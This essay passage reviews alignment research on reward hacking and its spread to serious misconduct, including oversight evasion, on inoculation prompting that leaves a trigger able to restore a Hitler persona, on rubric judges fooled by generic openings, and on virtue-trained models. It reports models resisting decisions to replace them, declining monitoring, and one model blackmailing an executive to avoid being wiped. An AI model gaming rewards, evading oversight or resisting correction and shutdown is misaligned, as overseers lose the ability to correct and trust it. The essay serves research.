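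The evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short coding tasks. The method also requires extra training, which might change more than the intended beliefs. More convincing documents for one party could distort the gap at any one stage, but wouldn't explain why the gap grew when every stage received the same documents. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to apply the new beliefs in complicated tasks. More capable models might also notice that the beliefs were implanted.

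These results don't refute Turner, whose "reward optimizer" reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the experiment, breaking the promise both completes the task and earns the reward, so the model never faces that choice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that comes closer to testing it. A user asked a late version of the model for an odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But this is one transcript, selected by the researchers. The wider results count against the idea that such models have learned only fixed habits, because a fixed habit wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about the grader.

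### From one hack to other misconduct

If learning to hack makes a model more responsive to graders, it may change other behaviour too. Researchers tested this with 8,993 invented tasks in which the prompt explained how the reward worked and made clear that the hack was forbidden. In one, a drone surveying a burnt warehouse could earn more reward by starting a fire. They trained GPT-4.1 to hack tasks where the hack did only minor harm, such as sending an unauthorised notification to a few phone users. It then successfully hacked 78 per cent of tasks where the hack did serious harm, up from 28 per cent before training. Training only on tasks without oversight raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks that required it to evade oversight from 23 to 50 per cent.

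A language model wrote all the tasks, and they have a similar structure, so some of this spread may come from familiarity with the format. The models also had far more information about their rewards than they would usually get. But serious misconduct became much more common even though the training rewarded only mild misconduct.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a broader effect called emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that reward hacking led to emergent misalignment in an Anthropic training set-up close to the one the company uses for its products.

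Ordinary safety training removed only some of the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that MacDiarmid and colleagues applied RLHF with chat-like prompts to models that had learned to hack. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agentic tests. A model that had misbehaved in 10 per cent of those tests before this training might still misbehave in 7 per cent afterwards. As with the coin, training corrected the behaviour only in the kind of situation it covered.

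### Permission to take the shortcut

Developers can prevent this spread by removing every hackable task, but they rarely find them all. Inoculation prompting offers some protection when a few remain. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the shortcut, then leave it out when people use the model. The model may still learn the shortcut, but developers hope it won't learn other misconduct as well.

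MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. When a model cheats against its instructions and earns a reward, training may reinforce a general tendency to misbehave. If the instructions permit the shortcut, the model can take it and still be an obedient assistant. Similarly, a poker player can bluff without becoming more willing to lie to friends, because the rules allow bluffing. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

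Dubiński and colleagues found that the suppressed behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions that requested an unusual format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler no more than 1 per cent of the time when the instruction was left out, but restoring it raised the rate to close to 100 per cent in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

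The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code while telling them they were malicious. Those models later gave misaligned answers when the prompt merely described them as truth-seeking. This is probably because training can succeed either by changing the model's behaviour everywhere or by teaching it to behave badly when it sees a certain kind of instruction, and inoculation makes the second easier to learn.

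The size of the gap depends heavily on the details of training. A different inoculation instruction for the Hitler data left a much narrower gap, and only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the training instruction produced misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1 had trained on another model's answers, but 11.6 per cent when it had trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably shares both advantages, since models learn from their own attempts and reason before answering. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

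Developers can't try every prompt that might bring the behaviour back, but they can narrow the search. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt restores more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activity before it answers is closer to its activity under the inoculation instruction. If a coding model was trained with permission to cheat, developers could start with prompts about tests and shortcuts, including prompts that forbid cheating.

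## Can an AI be trained towards the standards of an activity themselves?

Inoculation prompting can limit the damage a flawed reward does, but it doesn't repair the reward. Some researchers want training to aim more directly at what doctors, teachers or mathematicians would recognise as good work. Their proposals range in ambition from reinterpreting data that developers already collect to giving an AI a different structure of motivation.

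### The norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, instead of satisfying the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. For example, a pupil might want a chess tutor to name the best move, but a good tutor would give a hint. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which could differ between roles.

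On this view, preferences still count as evidence of what the role requires. Suppose designers are undecided about whether hints or full answers make for better tutoring. If 80 per cent of pupils would choose the full answer whichever method taught them more, their choices are no evidence either way. But if experienced tutors pick the better method 70 per cent of the time, each tutor who picks hints multiplies the odds in favour of hints by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If three tutors independently pick hints, the probability that hints are better rises from 50 to 93 per cent. The designers need to know how reliable the tutors are, however, and they can find that out only from something other than the tutors' preferences, such as how much pupils learn.

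A role can also have bad norms. A censor may do the job well and harm everyone who reads the newspapers. Negotiation should prevent this, but only if the people harmed take part in it. The role of general-purpose assistant, which matters most for current language models, also lacks a long tradition like that of medicine, whose norms doctors worked out over centuries. The companies that sell AI assistants largely write the norms for them.

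### Rubrics

Designers still have to turn a role's standards into a number. A rubric does this by splitting the standards into written criteria, which a judge checks one by one. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, uses rubrics that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

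Adding up points lets small merits make up for a serious omission. Suppose someone describes chest pain that spreads to the arm. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 4 for explaining the danger, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for plain language. A blunt reply that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 10 out of 20. A reply that does everything else but never mentions an ambulance also scores 10, and one more point for courtesy would put it ahead. A rule that any reply without the ambulance scores 0 would fix this case, but someone has to decide which criteria need such a rule.

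Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics for training in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Showing the judge every criterion and asking for one overall score worked better than adding up weighted verdicts on individual criteria. On a set of HealthBench questions, models trained with their best method scored up to 28 per cent higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that had no rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method that derives a checklist from each instruction. It was the only method in the comparison that improved results on all five benchmarks.

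However, judges often give credit for form. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Zenan Huang and colleagues report that their models learned to open by complimenting the user's question and close by praising their own answer. The researchers had to add a rubric that penalised both habits. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges sometimes passed replies that contained only a generic opening phrase, even when they had the correct answer to compare with. A criterion such as "explains the reasoning clearly" is vulnerable to this because a reply can look like an explanation without explaining anything.

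Designers can revise the criteria as training goes on. MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues (2025) compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier one and used the differences to write new criteria. This improved results by up to 8 per cent over a fixed rubric. This approach helps with faults that show up in a comparison, but less with merits nobody has thought of, just as no referee could have written a criterion for Szemerédi's new method before he invented it.

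### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer traces the problem to the idea that an AI should have a goal at all. In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), he argues that rational people align their actions with practices, in roughly MacIntyre's sense, and that AI systems should do the same. He describes a practice as a network of actions, habits, resources and ways of judging actions that sustains and develops itself.

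His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician wants there to be more good mathematics and pursues this by doing good mathematics. Someone who cares about honesty tries to spread it by honest means. In both cases the standard applies to both the action and its results, so the usual division between means and ends no longer holds.

Restricting the means also protects against mistakes about the end. Scientists who cared only about spreading the truth as they saw it would have reason to use propaganda, bribes and faked data whenever these worked better than research papers. Those who were wrong would spread their errors just as effectively. If scientists have to persuade one another through research, other scientists' criticism helps decide which ideas survive, so science doesn't depend on any one person being right about where it should go.

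Grietzer also doubts that "the total amount of good philosophy" means anything to an agent outside philosophy. An AI trying to maximize that total would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece if Aristotle's work is the best there is. It would also have to decide whether to count longer traditions for more, or discount those that repeat each other. He thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher deciding what to write next doesn't have to answer them, because she only needs to compare a few ways one tradition might continue.

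Grietzer also expects agents of this kind to be more stable. If a government promotes democracy with a secret police force, and pays it more for every enemy it reports, the force may become a threat to democracy. A government that used only democratic means would not have created the force. Grietzer thinks an AI's internal routines could go wrong in the same way, and that applying one standard to every routine would prevent it. This is an argument from analogy, and no experiment yet supports it.

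### When good work leads to more good work

"Promote x x-ingly" is practical only if acting well now tends to produce more good action later. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. He takes from Tao's essay the idea that excellent mathematics builds on earlier excellent work and tends to lead to more of it. The condition also requires that the mathematical actions that best meet the standard be roughly the most effective mathematical actions for increasing excellent mathematics in the future.

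The restriction to mathematical actions matters because robbing a bank to fund a department might do more for mathematics than any theorem. Even within mathematics, Grietzer claims only a rough match in ordinary circumstances. If a billionaire promised $100 billion for research on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, that would do more for the field than his best theorem.

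Bad practices can meet the condition as well as good ones. Propaganda can create an audience for more propaganda, and a corrupt official can use bribes to appoint others who take them. Grietzer acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves, so people still have to choose which practices are worth promoting.

The claim that excellent work leads to more excellent work is also hard to check, because it could be true by definition if "excellent" partly means "leads to more excellent work". Grietzer replies that the word refers to something only if a single property both fits mathematicians' judgements and leads to more work with that property, and that whether such a property exists is a factual question. But the evidence may take decades to gather, and training requires a reward much sooner.

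### A utility with two parts

Grietzer turns the idea into a decision rule for qualities such as kindness and honesty, which apply to every activity. Each action gets a rating for how well it shows the quality. The agent then adds two bounded amounts:

U(a) = q(a) + f(a).

Here q(a) depends on the quality of action a itself, and f(a) depends on the total quality the agent expects of its own later actions if it does a. The limit on f is tighter than the limit on q. Grietzer gives no numbers, so to apply the rule to a mathematician, suppose q can reach 10 and f can reach 3.

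| Action | Present quality | Future quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a strong theorem | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Publish a careless proof to secure a large grant | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Prove a slightly weaker theorem with a new, reusable method | 8.5 | 2 | 10.5 |

The mathematician gives up half a point of present quality for a method that will help later, but won't publish the careless proof for a grant of any size, because f levels off. For example, f could be 3(1 − e^(−F/50)), where F is the expected total quality of the mathematician's later work. An F of 20 then gives an f of about 1, an F of 55 gives 2, and an F of a million gives only 3. An agent that added q and F directly would take the grant, since 4 plus a million is more than 9 plus 20.

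Under this rule an agent will never give up more than 3 points of present quality for any future benefit, but it may give up nearly that much. For example, an action rated 6.5 with a future value of 3 beats one rated 9 with a future value of 0.4. How much misconduct the rule allows therefore depends on how much misconduct lowers an action's rating. Grietzer suggests that a fuller version could add a third part for the quality of other agents' actions.

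He hopes the same structure will suit properties that developers want in AI systems, such as transparency and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). An AI that simply maximised its lifetime corrigibility would have a perverse reason to stop people from ever making it less corrigible, by force if necessary. Under the two-part rule, resisting them would score so badly as a present action that the future benefit could not make up for it. He argues that an absolute rule such as "never lie" is also a poor substitute, because a capable system may work around it.

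### Four conditions for training

In an appendix, Grietzer considers reinforcement learning in which a reward model, probably a language model, rates each action for some quality x. The total reward for x levels off, as f does. He sets four conditions.

1. The quality must generalise. Reinforcing kind actions in some situations should make the system kinder in situations it has never met.
2. Acting well must pay its way. Someone who wants to be a great actor could become president of the United States first and use the fame to get good roles. A young actor in a regional theatre can instead earn better parts by acting well. If good action needs resources, there must usually be good actions that bring in enough of them to compete with seeking power in general.
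3. The quality must be able to grow alongside every ability the system needs. The most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but a kind manager can keep getting more effective without getting less kind.
4. The trained system must provide the basis for a better reward model, one that human experts think captures x more accurately than the last. Developers must be able to repeat this step.

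The third condition is particularly demanding. It requires that at every level, some change improves both kindness and effectiveness. But training may not find such a change. If ruthlessness raises a manager's results faster than better planning does, an algorithm that rewards both results and kindness may still increase ruthlessness. Developers could check for this by measuring both qualities throughout training, though Grietzer reports no such experiment.

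### The rating is still a proxy

A reward model supplies the quality rating, so the rating can fail in all the ways a learned reward can. If a fabricated proof deserves a 0 but looks rigorous enough to get 9.5, while an honest partial result gets 7, the two-part rule favours the fabrication. The same reward model also rates the system's later work, so a style it overrates today will raise the future term as well.

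The bounds do help with extreme errors, because a single mistake can no longer be worth a million points, which rules out the worst heavy-tailed cases. They help more with a KL penalty of strength λ, under which an action can become at most e^(R/λ) times as likely as in the reference policy, where R is the range of the reward. If R = 13, that limit is about 13 when λ = 5, but about 440,000 when λ = 1, which is too high to constrain training much. With a strong penalty, the bounds therefore reduce how strongly training pursues a mistaken rating, but they don't correct the rating.

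Experts can correct a rating by adding information that the reward model lacks, but only if they can see the error. In a study by Wen and colleagues, programmers who had ten minutes each accepted almost half of the trained model's faulty programs. Judging a whole reward model is harder than judging one program.

Repeated retraining lets each new reward model learn from the current system's work. But in Grietzer's scheme, the new reward model is developed from a system trained to score well with the old one, so it may miss the same flaws. Mistakes can also accumulate. If experts correctly recognise an improvement 90 per cent of the time, they have only a 35 per cent chance of making ten correct decisions in a row. Developers could reduce these risks by bringing in experts who took no part in earlier rounds and by keeping some expert-judged work out of training.

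Nor does training on the two-part utility guarantee that a system adopts it instead of aiming at whatever its grader rewards.

### Where does doing mathematics end?

Grietzer himself raises the difficulty of deciding which actions count as doing mathematics. A mathematician who writes a proof also picks up a pen, takes the bus to the office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician opens a programming tool, searches for papers and could, in principle, strip the Earth for computing power.

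The two-part rule requires a rating for every action, so designers must decide which actions count as part of doing mathematics. If only writing proofs counts, opening a programming tool gets a 0 for present quality, and the AI will choose any proof rated above 3 over a tool that would help with all its later proofs. If opening the tool gets credit for the proof it serves, stripping the Earth could get credit in the same way. Designers have to draw a line between the two cases, and the standards of mathematics don't specify where.

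The Gradient essay answers that practices have natural boundaries, which are steadier when a separate "support practice" handles resources and maintenance. For example, a couples' therapist helps a marriage without being part of it, and therapy has its own standards. Grietzer recognizes that this only shifts the problem, because an AI therapist might serve a couple on Mars very well but harvest the Earth to do so. A third layer of general virtues, which govern every activity, should prevent this by having the AI do therapy, or mathematics, carefully, kindly, honestly and accountably.

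The scheme's safety therefore depends more on general virtues than on the standards of any one practice, so it is important to know what happens when developers try to train these virtues into a model.

### Training on a written account of virtue

Two studies from 2026 tried this with constitutions, which are written principles that apply to all of a model's answers. Both used the first part of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answers a harmful request, the same model or a second one criticises and rewrites the answer using the constitution, and developers train on the rewritten answer. Anthropic's full method then adds reinforcement learning, but these studies left that step out, so they tested the effect of imitating revised answers, not of pursuing a reward for virtue.

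In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared four constitutions. Three drew on consequentialism, duty-based ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics, and the fourth described an AI subordinate to human authority. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small model, trained only to be helpful. They then trained it on 500 more examples of helpfulness and 500 revised answers. The revised answers covered either many kinds of harm, only harassment, or only illegal acts. Finally, they tested each version on 240 harmful requests.

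| Constitution | Harmful answers, trained on many harms | Trained only on harassment | Trained only on illegal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialism | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordination | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

The original model gave harmful answers 92.1 per cent of the time, so even narrow training had a large effect. This effect extended to harms that the researchers had removed from the training data. After training on harassment alone, the virtue-ethics model's rate of harmful answers about chemical and biological topics fell from 97.6 to 44.3 per cent. The consequentialist model's rate was lower, at 31.9 per cent. A constitution that works best on familiar harms may therefore not generalise best.

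The study provides less evidence about virtue itself. Every constitution had roughly the same rules about which requests to refuse, and the study didn't test those rules without an ethical theory, so the virtue-ethics text may have added little. The study also tested the models on 360 statements of ethical belief, and most moved towards the theory in their constitution. The test was uninformative for virtue ethics, because the original model already tended to agree with it.

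### Is a virtuous model harder to control?

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) looked for a downside to this kind of training. They trained models on similar virtue and subordination constitutions and, for Mistral 7B, also on a general "helpful and harmless" one. They tested how the models responded to harmful requests, and whether they showed attitudes and behaviour that the researchers thought would be dangerous in a far more capable system, such as wanting power or resisting oversight.

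The researchers measured this with several tests. In one, the model accepted or rejected 779 statements. In another, it worked as a company's email assistant and learned of a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it, and the researchers recorded whether it acted against the decision. To test for ordinary misconduct, they had managers order the assistant to approve something that the company's own expert had called unlawful or unsafe. The results below are for Qwen3.5-35B, a larger model. Its "helpful only" version had no constitution, and another version's constitution was little more than "Be virtuous".

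| | Helpful only | Full virtue text | "Be virtuous" | Subordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky responses to statements | 49.8% | 49.7% | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Acted against a decision affecting it | 54.3% | 51.2% | 43.7% | 29.3% |
| Complied with harmful requests | 11.1% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Approved the harmful act | 17.5% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 63.0% |

The subordinate model was the most likely to accept decisions about itself and to approve harmful acts, which it did about seven times as often as the virtuous model. The researchers conclude that developers face a trade-off, since a model that defers to people is also easier to misuse. They add that deference might harm the AI, if such systems ever have well-being. The same broad contrast between the virtuous and subordinate models appeared on Mistral-Large, though there even the virtuous model approved 63.3 per cent of the harmful acts.

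The title claims more than these figures show. The virtuous Qwen model was no riskier than the helpful-only one on the first two measures. It was riskier only in that it resisted more when someone pressed it over several turns to give up a power or a position, scoring 5.95 on a ten-point scale against the helpful-only model's 4.83. The table mostly shows that training for subordination lowers resistance.

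Another experiment gives the title more support. Del Pinal and colleagues took a Mistral 7B model that already had the helpful-and-harmless training and trained it on 1,000 additional examples. Virtue examples raised the share of risky responses from 32.3 to 52.9 per cent, while more of the original training raised it only to 36.6 per cent. But when a judge used stricter instructions that left less to its discretion, the share rose from 45.8 per cent to 54.8 per cent with virtue examples and 51.1 per cent with more of the original training, and the two trends no longer differed significantly.

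The measures are also broad. Thirteen kinds of statement counted towards the risk score, including a wish to be more creative, which the virtuous and helpful-only Qwen models both endorsed 90 per cent of the time. In the email test, both blackmail and a polite request to reconsider counted as acting against the decision, though a conscientious employee would often make such a request.

### Virtue ethics, or one version of it?

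Several of the full constitution's ten articles come close to describing the behaviour that the tests count as risky. They instruct the model to judge every instruction, to resist being shaped by approval or reward signals, and to refuse its own degradation. The last makes the model's own flourishing its ultimate good. In some of the training data, the rewriting model applied these articles to questions about oversight. One revised answer declined constant monitoring on the grounds that it would undermine the assistant's integrity. A model trained on such answers learns to object to monitoring whether or not a virtuous person would.

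The "Be virtuous" version partly separates the effect of the wording from that of the general idea. With it, the model acted against decisions 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent with the ten articles and 29.3 per cent with subordination, so the wording accounts for about a third of the gap. On decisions that reduced the model's independence from oversight, the shorter text lowered the rate from 36.0 to 25.4 per cent. A small part of the comparison is unreliable because the judge scored some of the shorter text's results using an earlier version of its instructions.

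The rest of the gap might come from the idea of virtue that the model learned from human writing, which describes how people with rights and standing should behave. A doctor of good character may reasonably resist an arbitrary dismissal, but it's less clear that an AI of good character should do so when nobody can yet check its judgement. MacIntyre's account of practices instead emphasises that learners must defer to existing standards and accept criticism, and Grietzer likewise lists accountability among the general virtues. Neither study tested a constitution that treated accepting correction as a virtue, so neither shows that virtue ethics in itself makes a model hard to control.

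Two language models rated the full text a good match for Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, at 7.5 and 8 out of 10. But even a text faithful to Aristotle can be only one of many possible accounts of virtue for an AI.

### Does a model have a character to train?

In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue is more than a tendency to give good answers; it is a stable disposition that holds when circumstances and incentives change. Some of the virtuous Qwen model's behaviour suggests that it had no such disposition. In one run, its instructions put business results ahead of ethics, and it learned that a new executive was about to wipe it. It found evidence of his affair in the company's email and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan, even though its constitution forbade exploiting anyone's vulnerability.

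A single run proves little, but the pattern across the ten tests of misconduct is more informative. In nine of them, the model approved the harmful act between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. In the tenth, where the company wanted to launch a drug that might seriously harm about 3 per cent of patients, it approved 48 per cent of the time. We would not consider a person reliably honest or just if they almost never approved fake signatures or contaminated food but released an unsafe drug about half the time.

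Human character may also be less stable than the tradition assumes. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those in no hurry, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris have used such results to question whether people have virtues in the traditional sense. If they're right, language models aren't unusual in being inconsistent. Inconsistency would still matter more in a model, because thousands of copies can fail in the same way in the same situation.

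The main aim of Majid Ghasemi and Mark Crowley's *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is to train dispositions that last when incentives, partners or settings change. The paper criticises fixed rules for coping badly with ambiguity, and single rewards for hiding trade-offs between values. Under its proposal, systems would learn from imperfect but well-behaved examples, keep conflicting objectives separate, and be penalised for straying from a model of virtuous behaviour that people can update. This penalty resembles the KL penalty, except that it pulls the system towards a standard of conduct instead of towards its starting point.

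Ghasemi and Crowley say less than Grietzer about what makes a quality worth promoting and more about how to tell whether a system has it. Their programme also relies on proxies, because someone has to choose the examples and define the traits. But it suggests a better test of virtue training than average scores on a fixed set of questions. Developers could train a model on nine of the ten misconduct situations, then change the company, the pressure and the reward for going along, and see whether the model still refuses to release the drug.
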